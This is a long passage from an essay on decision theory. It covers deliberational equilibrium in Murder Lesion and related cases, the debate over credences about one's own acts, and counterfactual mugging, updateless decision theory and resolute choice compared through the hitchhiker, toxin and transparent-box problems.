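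In a 2009 talk, Joyce called this way of revising beliefs "free" and contrasted it with a "constrained" one, in which the deliberator keeps her credence in each act fixed, given the presence or absence of the lesion. However inclined she feels to shoot, a constrained deliberator thinks she has only a 10% chance of doing so if she lacks the lesion. She also ends with a credence of 0.25 in the lesion, but her credence in shooting is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. Joyce leaned towards the constrained method then, but in his later paper he pointed out a difficulty with it. If a miss were worth 1 instead of −30, shooting would be better with or without the lesion. A constrained deliberator would know this and still have to think herself at least 20% likely not to shoot, which is hard to reconcile with regarding herself as free.

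### Acting only on full information

Joyce thinks Egan misapplies CDT by having the agent act on the initial value of 2. Joyce attributes two principles to CDT. Current Evaluation requires an agent to value each act by its causal expected utility under her present credences. Full Information allows her to act on those values only if her credences reflect all the free evidence about what her acts are likely to cause.

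Joyce compares Egan's agent to a blackjack player who has seen one of her two cards and can look at the other for free. She should ask for another card if her total is 16 or less, and stand if it is 17 or more. If she puts the chance of 17 or more at 0.4, asking for a card has the higher expected value, but she would be foolish to ask before looking. In Murder Lesion, the free evidence is that shooting looks best to you. This should make you more confident that you will shoot, and so more confident that you have the lesion. Whenever the expected utility of shooting is above or below 0, you still have evidence of this kind to take in, so you have taken in everything only when your credence in the lesion is 0.25. Shooting and refraining then have equal expected utility, and Joyce concludes that you may do either or choose between them at random.

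Joyce adds a condition that limits the argument. Suppose that a chance device in your brain will produce the lesion with probability 0.2 at the moment you act, whatever you have been thinking. Your preferences are then no evidence about the lesion, and shooting keeps its value of 2. Joyce says you should shoot, just as you would if you were healthy but your gun misfired 20% of the time.

The blackjack comparison is imperfect because the player cannot tell in advance which way the hidden card will move her credence, and on average she expects it to stay at 0.4. Someone who knows Skyrms's model can foresee that her credence in the lesion will rise from 0.2 to 0.25, so by the Reflection principle she should move to 0.25 at once. Joyce partly accepts this. He says that a perfectly rational agent who thinks she is free would never have held the initial credences, and that only someone who doesn't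 immediately see what her beliefs imply has to reach the equilibrium by reasoning.

The new credence may also be inaccurate. In Joyce's 2009 version, exactly 30% of the people who know the facts of the case have the lesion, but deliberation leads to a credence of 50%. If everyone in this group started with the same beliefs and reasoned identically, they would all reach 50%, whether or not they had the lesion. Joyce could reply that preferences are then uninformative, as with the chance device, so the agent should stay at 30% and shoot. His argument for permitting either act therefore works only if agents differ in some way that they discover by deliberating.

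A critic may still find shooting absurd when it is very strong evidence of the lesion. Joyce considers a version in which, at equilibrium, 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot and only 0.1% of the others do. An agent who starts with a credence of 0.25 in having the lesion would be about 99.7% sure of it once she had decided to shoot. Joyce still regards the acts as equally good, because shooters almost always miss but people who refrain almost always give up a chance to kill Alfred. This verdict follows from CDT, but it will convince only someone who already agrees that an agent should ignore what her choice indicates about the lesion when she compares the two acts.

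### Decisions as credences

Arntzenius uses the same dynamics but concludes that CDT must also require a rational person's credences to be in equilibrium when she finishes deliberating. He calls the result deliberational decision theory.

At equilibrium, Johnny gives some credence to pressing and some to refraining. Game theorists would call this a mixed decision, which they usually think of as choosing an act with a certain probability. Arntzenius objects that people rarely have a chance device to choose for them, and that someone who had one would face a different problem, with a new option for every setting of the device. He therefore tentatively identifies a mixed decision with a person's credences at the end of deliberation. On this view, which he admits is odd, decision theory evaluates only her credences about what she will do, and doesn't classify any act as rational or irrational.

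If p is Johnny's credence that he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9p, and pressing is worth

0.9p × (−100) + (1 − 0.9p) × 10 = 10 − 99p.

This is 0 when p is 10/99 (about 0.10), which makes his credence that he is a psychopath 1/11. Arntzenius's paper gives 10/110 for pressing and 9/110 for being a psychopath, but with those figures pressing would be worth 1, so Johnny would still have a reason to become more confident that he will press.

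Arntzenius proves that an equilibrium exists whenever there are finitely many acts and situations and the updating rule is continuous, so that small changes in the initial credences produce only small changes in the updated ones. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a suitable space to itself maps at least one point to itself. The continuity requirement rules out a predictor who pays a person only if her final credences fall short of certainty. Arntzenius thinks no such predictor could exist in a world with continuous physical laws. Schwarz notes that whether an equilibrium exists also depends on how one models indecision. Every decision problem has an equilibrium in Skyrms's models, but some problems have none in other models.

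An agent's beliefs can stop changing even when another act would be better. Under the sample rule, an agent who is certain that she will refrain from shooting stays certain, because multiplying a credence of 0 never raises it, although shooting would then be worth 7.9 to her. Arntzenius excludes this by requiring the rule to raise the total credence of the acts that beat the status quo. Joyce's account assumes that deliberation starts with every act still open.

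One attraction of Arntzenius's theory is its connection to game theory. Suppose that several players treat one another's acts like states of nature, start with the same credences about everyone's acts, see no correlation between those acts, and know one another's updating rules. Skyrms showed that their deliberational equilibria are then exactly the Nash equilibria of the game, the combinations of mixed decisions in which no player can gain by changing only her own. Arntzenius acknowledges that these assumptions are strong.

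In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's proposal, also defended by David Wallace, calculates expected utility incorrectly in many of these cases. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account, in which deliberation proceeds similarly.

Evidentialists can use the dynamics too. Huttegger applies them to Ellery Eells's "tickle" defence of EDT, in which an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the world from her act, so she would take both of Newcomb's boxes. This requires her conditional credences to change during deliberation. If Mary's stay the same, EDT will still favour taking box A alone.

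### Whether deliberation has to finish

Armendt (2019) argues in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that CDT needs neither Joyce's principle nor Arntzenius's requirement. In his view, CDT's recommendations are correct at every stage of deliberation, given the agent's beliefs at that stage. An agent who has to act in Murder Lesion with a credence of 0.2 in having the lesion should shoot. An agent who already thinks they probably have the lesion should refrain, and one who has reached equilibrium may do either.

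Armendt offers an explanation for the intuition that shooting is irrational. People start with the advice to shoot, realise that a person who prefers shooting probably has the lesion, and stop there. If they went one step further, they would see that a person who refrains probably lacks the lesion and would have hit Alfred if they had shot. Egan judges CDT's original advice by the beliefs people hold when they stop. Given those beliefs, CDT would also advise refraining, so Armendt sees no error in what it recommends at either time.

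His account fits people with limited time better than Arntzenius's or Joyce's. Deliberation can take more time than it is worth, and the equilibrium is hard to calculate when the stakes and correlations are uneven. Joyce would also allow an agent to stop early if continuing were not worth it. Armendt suggests a shortcut that is compatible with all three accounts. Someone who recognises that deliberation would end in a tie between her options can just pick one.

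Armendt's account allows the timing of an interruption to determine what is rational. Suppose the man in Damascus always becomes 90% confident that he will choose whichever city currently looks better. His confidence that he will choose a given city will swing between 90% and 10% indefinitely, and Armendt's advice will depend on when the man runs out of time. If the man makes progressively smaller adjustments, he can settle at 50%. Armendt acknowledges that deliberation in discrete steps can oscillate like this, and that a stable equilibrium isn't guaranteed when there are more than two options.

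### Credences about one's own acts

All of these accounts assume that a deliberator can have credences about which act she will choose. Wolfgang Spohn denied this in 1977, and Isaac Levi later summarised his own version of the denial as "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) argues from betting. Suppose that you can do a or b and strictly prefer a, and someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if you do a. You can take the bet and do a, so you should be willing to pay any price up to $1. If your credence is the rate at which you would bet, you must already be certain that you will do a. Levi holds that an act you are certain you will not perform is not an option for you, so b was never an option and a theory of choice would have nothing to rule out.

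Wlodek Rabinowicz replies that you might be willing to take the bet together with doing *a* but not on its own, since you might doubt that you will do *a*. Levi answers that you choose the bet and the act together, so you cannot doubt that you will do *a*. He claims that credences about one's options are useless for deliberation because they cannot determine the expected values used in the choice, but he does not claim that having them is incoherent.

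Levi's argument is also a problem at equilibrium, where you prefer neither act. If your credence in shooting is 9/28, you should consider $0.32 about a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if you shoot. But since you are otherwise indifferent, you could buy the bet, shoot and make $0.68. So the equilibrium credence cannot be an ordinary betting rate. It could still be a prediction based on your inclinations, if credences can be something other than betting rates. In his 2009 talk, Joyce said that act credences are predictions only during deliberation, and that at equilibrium they measure the relative strength of the agent's motives. At equilibrium, the agent believes that people with her motives shoot with a certain probability, but not necessarily that she will.

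Joyce concluded that a rational agent ends up leaning towards refraining, which partly fits Egan's intuition. In the 2009 example, however, the result depends on how the agent revises her beliefs. Her final credence that she will shoot is 0.4 under the constrained method and 0.6 under the free method, and Joyce said he had no principled argument for ruling out the free method.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the ban on having credences about your own acts while you deliberate about them. This afternoon, you might give even odds to having red wine with dinner. Under the ban, you would lose that credence when you started to choose and regain a credence once you had decided. Hájek asks why this should happen, since neither change comes from conditioning on evidence. The ban also rules out some credences about things other than your acts. If you are sure that your wife will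 worry if and only if you holiday in Iraq, then while you are choosing where to go, you cannot have a credence about whether she will worry.

Murder Lesion shows how serious this spreading is. With the conditional credences of 2/3 and 1/19, a credence of 0.2 in the lesion implies a credence of 0.24 in shooting. If you cannot have a credence in shooting, you must give up either your credence in the lesion or the conditional credences. If you give up your credence in the lesion, it could be anything from 1/19 to 2/3, and shooting could be worth anything from 7.9 to −16.7. If you give up the conditional credences instead, shooting is worth 2, and according to CDT you should shoot. The ban therefore rules out Joyce's reply to Egan and does not give causal decision theorists another.

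Liu and Price defend the ban as a special case of a wider point about self-knowledge, the "transparency" of a person's present states of mind. To find out whether you believe something, you normally consider whether it is true. Similarly, you would work out what you will do by considering what to do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) also distinguishes between these two questions, using the example of a volunteer whose brain contains a chip that lets neuroscientists control her thoughts. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them, so she can predict the walk without having decided to take it. The example shows that predicting is not deciding, but someone can accept this and still hold that a person may do both at once.

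### More than one equilibrium

Murder Lesion has a unique equilibrium as long as neither act starts with a credence of 0, but other problems have several. Suppose a perfect predictor puts $10 in the left box if he expects you to take it, and $1 in the right box if he expects you to take that one. If your credence in taking the left box is p, the left box has an expected value of 10p and the right box 1 − p. You will become certain of taking the left box if p starts above 1/11, and the right box if it starts below. An agent who starts below 1/11 gets only $1, but doesn't regret the choice because the left box is empty.

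Arntzenius regards this as unfortunate for an ideally rational person. He says that such a person has no need to deliberate and is always in an equilibrium with utility at least as high as any other's. This condition gives the intuitive answer in the two-box example, but it works less well in Gupta's example of cigar types, cigarette types and abstainers. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent who is sure that each type acts in character is in equilibrium if she is certain that she will abstain, which is worth 10. She is also in equilibrium if she is evenly divided between cigars and cigarettes, which are worth 9.5 each. Arntzenius's condition therefore requires her to be certain that she is an abstainer, even if she has a strong urge to smoke.

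The condition thus makes her adopt a belief because it would be good news if true, which is close to the fault that causal decision theorists find in EDT. Deliberation avoids this by starting from her evidence. If her initial credence in abstaining is 0.02, she will end up in the smoking equilibrium. The same is true for any initial credence in abstaining below about 0.90, if she divides the rest evenly. The starting point is arbitrary in the two-box case, but here it carries information about what sort of person she is.

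Attitudes to risk can also change the equilibrium. Solomon, who considers dynamic deliberation promising, asks how it interacts with risk aversion. In the Frustrater, an agent chooses between two boxes and an envelope containing $40. A risk-neutral agent facing a perfect predictor ends up dividing her credence between the boxes, which are then worth $50 each, and gives none to the envelope. Suppose instead that a risk-averse agent squares probabilities, has credence e that she will take the envelope, and divides the rest equally between the boxes. Each box is then worth 25(1 + e²) to her. This equals 40 when e is about 0.77, so she may take the envelope but does not have to.

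### Regret after equilibrium

At equilibrium, Johnny's credences give him no reason to change them. But he still has to press the button or leave it alone, and he will regret either choice once he is sure of it, just as he would have without deliberating. Arntzenius's theory satisfies the maxim against foreseeable regret only if Johnny's decision is his final state of belief rather than the act that follows. For anyone who wanted a reason to press or refrain, the theory avoids the regret mainly by redefining what a decision is.

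Joyce accepts the regret. At equilibrium in Murder Lesion, you think there is a 25% chance that the facts would warrant regret at shooting and a 75% chance that they would warrant regret at refraining. Warranted regret is over a loss of 30 if you shoot and a missed gain of 10 if you refrain, so the expected loss is 7.5 either way. This explains why the acts are tied before you choose, but they are no longer tied once you have chosen. With the conditional credences held fixed, taking back a decision to shoot would be worth 16.7 to you, and taking back a decision to refrain would be worth 7.9.

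Spencer and Wells use this kind of reversal to argue against maximising causal expected utility. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) reports that they reject any rule that tells an agent to maximise a quantity to which she lacks "stable access". She has stable access to a quantity if she can know that some act maximises it, and can still know this on condition that she performs the act. An agent who reaches equilibrium in Murder Lesion still lacks stable access, because shooting is tied for best beforehand but is worse than refraining on condition that she shoots.

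Deliberation also fails to protect the buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example. Some box always looks better to him than declining, so at equilibrium he gives declining no credence and still buys a box. If he foresees this on Monday, he will still pay to cancel the offer, because deliberating on Tuesday cannot bind him to refuse.

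## Committing to a policy before the evidence arrives

The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example would keep his 20 cents if he could decide on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday and be sure of following through. Under the five conditions of the decomposition proof, such a decision would be pointless, because an agent that conditions on its evidence already follows its best plan. But a predictor can easily break the condition that payoffs in one branch do not depend on what the agent would do in another.

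### Paying in one branch for a prize in another

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, gives a simple case. A predictor whom the agent has every reason to trust tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $100, but only if he predicts that it would have paid after heads. The agent first hears of this game when the coin has already landed heads and the predictor is asking for his money. (Nesov's own figures are $100 and $10,000, and his agent loses on tails.)

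If the predictor is always right, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45 before the toss, and refusing is worth 0. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, though its preferences haven't changed and it has updated correctly. The proof fails because the act after heads now affects both terms of the sum. It contributes −10 to the heads branch and 100 to the tails branch, but an agent that has conditioned on heads counts only the −10.

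Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If he is right with probability r, paying is worth 50r − 5 on average and refusing is worth 50 − 50r, so paying is better whenever r is above 0.55.

Nesov rules out some ordinary reasons for paying. The agent will never meet the predictor again, so it has no reputation to protect. The coin is deterministic, so there is no parallel world in which a copy of the agent collects the prize. Although EDT favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, it also gives no reason to pay here, because the agent is certain that the coin landed heads and paying cannot be evidence that it will receive anything. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists both CDT and EDT as refusing.

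Nesov's problem depends on the agent knowing that the coin really landed heads. Suppose instead that the predictor simulates the agent after tails, telling the simulation that the coin landed heads, and runs no simulation after heads. An agent that is asked for $10 should then give even odds to being the simulation. If it cares about the real agent's money, paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45, so it should pay under CDT. This makes the simulation case easier than Nesov's.

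A commenter on Nesov's post offers a more familiar case. Two tickets remain in a lottery for $10,000. While you are out, your neighbour pays $100 for one on your behalf. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Many people would feel that they owed it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But another commenter points out that your continuing friendship with your neighbour gives you a reason to pay him that does not apply to the predictor.

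### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In one of Derek Parfit's problems, a driver finds a man dying in the desert. She is an excellent judge of people and will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. He has no money with him, and nobody in the city can make him pay. Suppose he values his life at 1,000 and the fare at 1.

The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem has a similar structure. In it, the predictor fills box A only for people who will leave the visible dollar. The table assumes perfect predictors.

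| Problem | Value of each policy beforehand | Value of each act when the time comes |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | pay 45, refuse 0 | pay −10, refuse 0 |
| Hitchhiker, in the city | pay 999, refuse 0 | pay 999, refuse 1,000 |
| Transparent boxes, with A full | take A alone 10, take both 1 | take A alone 10, take both 11 |

In all three problems, the better policy requires an act that both CDT and EDT reject when the time comes. The hitchhiker pays for a benefit that he has already received, and Mary leaves a dollar behind with $10 in front of her, but the agent in Nesov's problem pays for a prize that it knows it will never get. If the driver is infallible, no one who would refuse to pay reaches the city, so nobody receives the payoff of 1,000. In contrast, half of the people who would pay Nesov's predictor lose $10. A person could therefore pay the driver and refuse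 the predictor without inconsistency.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that many of the undergraduates he taught who favoured taking one box in the original problem came to agree that their reasoning also applied to transparent boxes. They argued that committing to take one box would make the predictor likely to fill it. EDT recommends taking both boxes when they are transparent, so these students were not evidentialists.

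### Outside constraints and intentions

An agent can commit itself by changing its later options or payoffs. An agent that knew about Nesov's game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $100 to a third party if it refused to pay. After heads, it would then lose $10 by paying and $100 by refusing, so any decision theory would favour paying.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes this kind of binding formally by adding to each choice point in a decision tree one new act for every complete strategy the agent could follow. Each new act leads directly to the outcome that its strategy would have produced. An agent in the enlarged tree only has to pick the best of these acts. Schwarz adds that someone who has bound herself this way no longer makes a decision when the time comes, because she is just carrying out her earlier plan.

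Meacham distinguishes this from willpower, the ability to make a plan and carry it through. Willpower does not help an agent that follows standard decision theory at every choice point. If its plan calls for an act that the theory forbids at the time, the agent must violate the theory to carry out the plan.

Forming an intention does not add options or change payoffs, so it is not binding in Meacham's first sense. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) shows how an agent can fail as a result. In Spohn's version, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, a scientist offers you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The payment depends only on whether a brain scanner detects the intention, so you do not have to drink the toxin to be paid.

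Suppose the illness would be as bad for you as losing $500. Forming the intention and then drinking is worth $9,500, while doing neither is worth $0. But by noon the scan is over, and drinking will leave you the equivalent of $500 worse off whatever the scan showed. If you always choose by looking at what can still happen, you will not drink the toxin tomorrow. You can foresee this tonight, and you cannot sincerely intend to do something you are sure you will not do. A contract to forfeit $1,000 if you did not drink would solve the problem, because drinking would then be the better choice at noon and you could sincerely intend it. The intention alone fails because it does not change your reasons at noon.

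### A rule that chooses policies

The agent could instead use a decision rule that evaluates policies and not single acts. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), the best-known rule of this kind, in 2009. The agent finds the policy π that maximises

Σ P(S) × U(outcome of π in S), summed over the states S,

where P is its prior probability function. On learning E, it performs π(E), the act that this policy prescribes for E. Versions of UDT differ in whether the agent chooses the whole policy at once or only its response to the evidence it has.

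Despite the theory's name, a UDT agent does respond to evidence. In the boat example, it follows the surveyor's advice, just as a conditioning agent would. Unlike a conditioning agent, it uses the evidence only to find out which part of its policy applies, and does not re-evaluate the policy by its new probabilities. Under the conditions of the decomposition proof, the two agents choose the same acts, apart from ties. They can differ when a predictor links the branches.

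After heads, a UDT agent pays Nesov's predictor $10 because paying is part of the policy with an expected value of $45. It needs no contract or earlier decision to do so. It also pays the driver, leaves the dollar in box B and drinks the toxin. The formula does not specify whether the agent should rank policies by their causal effects or, as EDT would, by what they are evidence for.

### Whether a past plan gives a reason to act

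UDT specifies an act after heads, but the agent may still ask why it should perform an act that it now expects to do only harm. Some philosophers, including Edward McClennen, answer that having a good plan is itself a reason to carry it out. McClennen's resolute agent follows its original plan even when it later judges another option better. Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* gives the practical argument for resoluteness. An agent that plans around its later choices often has to settle for its second-best outcome, while a resolute agent obtains the best one without needing a binding device. If the purpose of a decision rule is to serve the agent's goals, the resolute rule is better.

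Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about the hitchhiker. If the man could rig a bomb to blow off his arm unless he paid in the city, he would want to. It then seems simpler to skip the bomb and just pay.

David Gauthier argues that an agent should assess whole ways of deliberating by how well they serve its preferences, and then act on the best of them. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) explains his proposal with an example from Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen at different times. Suppose each gets 1 if both harvest alone and 2 if they help each other, while a farmer who takes help without returning it gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Once the first farmer has received help, he does better by not returning it. The second farmer foresees this and does not help, so each gets 1. They could get 2 each if the first farmer were able to sincerely assure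 the second that he would return the help.

To make this possible, Gauthier has the first farmer compare, when the time comes to keep his word, how well he will do by keeping it with how well he would have done if he had never given it. He should break his word only if keeping it leaves him worse off. Here he gets 2 by keeping his word and would have had 1 if he had never given it, so he helps.

By this test, the hitchhiker should pay, since 999 is better than the 0 he would have had without an assurance. The person offered the toxin should drink it, since 9,500 is better than 0. But in Nesov's problem, if the coin lands heads, the agent loses $10 by keeping a commitment to pay and would have lost nothing had it made no commitment. Gauthier's test therefore doesn't require it to pay, and a predictor who knew this would never give it the $100. To justify paying, the agent would have to compare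 expected values before the toss, as a UDT agent does.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* mentions the worry that agents who follow such procedures let the "dead hand of the past" move them, but its main objection is that Gauthier's argument requires a constant standard for judging a way of deliberating. The farmer's preferences can serve as that standard because they do not change. But suppose someone resolves to watch one television episode and, when it ends, prefers to watch another. By her preferences at that moment, the best strategy for the whole evening is one that allows a second episode.

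The agent in Nesov's problem resembles the farmer in one respect and the viewer in another. It wants money throughout, but its expectations about which policy will bring it money have changed. Paying is better if success means money as judged by the prior, which is a constant standard, but refusing is now better if success means money as judged by the agent's current probabilities, which have shifted. The argument from success therefore cannot settle the matter until we know which probabilities define success.

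### Spohn's early decision

Spohn defends drinking the toxin without departing from CDT. He thinks the usual analysis goes wrong by placing the agent's decision at noon, although the scientist asked for a decision by midnight. An agent that has really decided by midnight also intends not to reconsider. Its decision is a common cause of the scanner's reading and the drinking. The agent then compares a decision that causes $10,000 and a few hours of illness with one that causes neither, so under CDT it should decide to drink.

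Spohn illustrates the role of the decision with two stories about smoking. In the first, a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. A person with the desire may as well smoke. In the second, the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking. A rational person would avoid having the desire, and so would not smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem is like the second story, because the decision to take one box influences the prediction.

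But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent starts to deliberate only after the prediction. Spohn suggests that a rational person may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, just as she has a settled opinion about whether there are polar bears in Africa without having considered the question. He admits that this may be the weak point of his account. His account shows that an early decision would be worth having if it were binding, but it gives no reason to an agent that deliberates after the coin lands heads and finds no such commitment.

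### What success can justify

Verbeek agrees that resolute choice is sometimes rational but denies that its success proves this. He discusses David Velleman's argument that we do not choose which rule of rational choice is correct, any more than we choose which belief is true. If we did choose, we would need another rule for making that choice, and that rule's rationality would be in question too. Verbeek thinks this argument is decisive only for those who already regard accepting a rule as a matter of belief. A pragmatist can reply that success is all we can ask of a rule.

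The toxin puzzle shows why that reply is troubling. The resolute agent gets the money because the scanner detects that it is resolute, and drinking the toxin contributes nothing. According to Verbeek, a critic will compare this to arguing that you should believe in resoluteness because the belief benefits you.

Gauthier replies that actions and beliefs differ in this respect. A person in Stalin's Russia might see that her life would go better if she believed everything the party said, despite the evidence against it. But nobody can recognise, when acting, that an act will make her life go better and still think that procedures aimed at success do not support it. Verbeek answers that Gauthier should have compared success in action with truth in belief. Galileo could not have recognised that a claim was true while holding that his methods for finding the truth did not support it. So a rule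 of choice, like a method of inquiry, can be correct or incorrect whether or not it succeeds.

Verbeek keeps a weaker condition, that an agent must justifiably believe its rule will succeed. He also holds that no one should perform an act after realising that it leads to failure. In Nesov's problem, the agent is justified before the toss in expecting the policy of paying to succeed, but after heads it knows that paying will fail. Verbeek limits his discussion to choices under certainty, so he does not say how to weigh these two judgements, but his second requirement seems to favour refusing. According to Verbeek, McClennen considers resolute choice superior only when the earlier and later selves can agree on which outcome is best, so McClennen's claim may not extend to this case either.

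### The later self as a separate decider

Hedden's view that a person's only options are her present decisions leads to a more general objection. He supports the view with the case of two hikers who have the same beliefs and desires and come to a swollen creek that only one of them can in fact cross. It would be strange to say that one ought to cross and the other ought to turn back, so what each ought to do must depend on her present state of mind. On this view, requirements of rationality apply to "time-slices", a person as she is at a particular moment.

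DiGiovanni applies time-slice rationality to UDT. The agent before the evidence arrives (the earlier self) and the agent afterwards (the later self) mostly share the same values, but they have different evidence, and no single set of beliefs has authority over both. The later self should treat the earlier one as it would any other agent it might need to coordinate with. Their combined choices may bring about a loss, but neither self controlled the whole outcome.

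In the problem with transparent boxes, the earlier self wants the later self to take only box A. If the earlier self can bind the later self to do so, it should, and ordinary decision theory already explains why. But intending that the later self leave the dollar doesn't bind the later self. According to DiGiovanni, it doesn't oblige the later self either, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. When the later self sees that A is full, it knows that it can get $10 by leaving the dollar or $11 by taking it too.

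A defender of policies might say that the earlier and later selves both want box A to contain the $10. DiGiovanni agrees, but replies that the later self can no longer make this more likely, since it is certain of what the box contains. The defender might add that taking only A is the policy that earns the most money, even in the later self's view. But this is true only when policies are judged by the prior, which leaves the box's contents uncertain, and the later self is already certain of them. Appealing to the prior here assumes what UDT's critics deny.

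People regularly carry out intentions they formed earlier. DiGiovanni answers that in most of these cases, either nothing relevant has changed in the meantime or the first decision already determined the behaviour. In others, the person still has motives that support the intention when the time comes to act. Someone who meant to go to the gym has already made the effort of getting ready, and someone who promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. He finds it hard to imagine preparing himself to leave the money behind and then feeling worse about taking both boxes once he could see into them.

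DiGiovanni also answers Carlsmith's question about the bomb. Suppose the hitchhiker's mother, who cares about his survival as much as he does, meets him and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. The mother is glad that her son is alive, but burning the money would do nothing for him. According to DiGiovanni, the man in the city is in the same position with respect to his earlier self.

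DiGiovanni grants that convincing oneself beforehand that UDT is correct may be useful. He worries that people will extend the belief to cases where it isn't useful. For example, they may overestimate how firmly their intentions bind them, and so accept the disadvantages of a commitment without having gained its benefits.

### Replies on behalf of policies

Another comment on Nesov's post gives the most common reply. If the coin landed tails and the predictor told you that you missed the prize because he foresaw that you would refuse to pay, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. Being that sort of person means paying when asked, so to be one, you have to pay when the coin lands heads. This is a good reason to want the disposition to pay before the toss. A time-slice theorist can accept it and add that after heads, the disposition is no longer of any use to you.

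A symmetric version of the problem seems to strengthen the case for paying, but someone could accept the argument in that version and still refuse after heads in the original. In the symmetric version, the predictor asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $100 if it would have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $90, and one that always refuses gets nothing. EDT can favour paying here without any appeal to policies. If the agent thinks it would act the same way on either side, paying now is evidence that it would also have paid on the other, and so that it will receive the $100. Paying in the original problem provides no such evidence.

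Others blame the agent's inability to bind itself. Hedden notes that some might take a bad outcome over time to show that a rational agent must be able to make decisions that govern its later selves. He cites Michael Bratman and Christine Korsgaard among the philosophers who emphasise this ability. Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents need it.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offer a different defence of standard decision theory. They argue that rational agents that cannot bind themselves can be exploited in some situations. Meacham extracts from their argument what he calls the Binding Principle, on which a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves. By this principle, the hitchhiker's death would be no objection to CDT, since a CDT agent that could bind itself in the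 desert would survive. Meacham points out that the principle would also affect the argument from wealth against CDT in Newcomb's problem. He rejects the principle, comparing it to the claim that a theory's bad results do not matter if they arise only for agents that cannot randomise. A theory of choice also has to work as advice for agents that lack these abilities, so it is fair to judge it by how they fare.

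Another proposal is to keep CDT or EDT as the theory of choice, specifying how acts are connected to outcomes, and add a separate theory of commitment. The second theory tells the agent to act as it would have bound itself to act, and to adopt this principle as early as possible. Someone who accepts both can say that paying after heads is the worse choice by her decision theory, and that she pays out of loyalty to a policy. The proposal gives much the same practical advice as UDT without claiming that time-slice theorists have misunderstood rational choice. Some supporters of UDT think the proposal gives up too much, because they want a single account of rationality that an agent can follow.

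The division is useful because the two questions are separate. An agent that accepts EDT must still decide whether to evaluate its options by its prior or its updated probabilities. But the later self can ask why it should stick to a policy, just as it could ask why it should be resolute. The theory has a clear answer only for an agent that adopted the principle earlier and cannot depart from it, and Schwarz would say that this agent is no longer deciding.

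A case devised by William MacAskill shows how demanding it can be to keep to a policy chosen in advance. In one variation, the agent must take one of two boxes and can see that the left one contains a live bomb. Taking the right one means a few hours of cleaning. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because he expected the agent to take the right box. He would have put nothing in the left box if he had expected the agent to take it. Before the prediction, a policy of always taking the left box would almost certainly spare the agent the cleaning, with a negligible risk of death. If the agent would accept that risk and adopt the policy, keeping to it now means taking the left box despite seeing the bomb, and burning to death.

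### Which earlier standpoint counts

So far, "before the evidence arrives" has meant just before the toss. A commenter on Nesov's problem added a second predictor, which shows that the choice of standpoint matters. This predictor gives the agent $100 if he predicts that it would refuse to pay the first predictor. He tosses no coin and asks for nothing. Suppose the agent is equally likely to meet either predictor.

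| Standpoint | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent knows which predictor it will meet | 22.5 | 50 |
| After it meets the first predictor, before the toss | 45 | 0 |
| After heads | −10 | 0 |

At the outset, the agent should commit to refusing. Just before the toss it should commit to paying, and after the coin lands heads it would again rather refuse. If the chance of meeting the second predictor is p, paying is worth 45(1 − p) at the outset and refusing is worth 100p, so paying is better only when p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. The instruction to act as one would have committed to act is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the time of the commitment.

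In Nesov's problem, moreover, the agent learns about the game and the result of the toss together, so it never knew the rules without knowing the result. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the probability of 0.5 in the calculation comes from if the agent already knows how the coin landed. The agent can work out what it would have thought if it had known only the rules, but it is hard to see why it should defer to an earlier self that never existed. DiGiovanni makes this objection to some uses of UDT.

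Meacham considers "cohesive" decision theories, which resemble UDT and evaluate strategies by the agent's initial credences. Because the same credences are used throughout, the theory's recommendations at different times no longer conflict. But they then depend on what those credences were, including how likely the agent thought it was to meet each kind of predictor.

Schwarz raises the same difficulty with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The setup matches the original problem, except that the predictor fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. With Mary's sums and a perfect predictor, people disposed to take one box in the original get $1, and people disposed to take both get $11. If q is the chance of facing Newcomb's Revenge rather than the original, the disposition to take one box is worth 10 − 9q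 dollars on average, and the disposition to take both is worth 1 + 10q. The one-box disposition is better only if q is below 9/19, or about 0.47.

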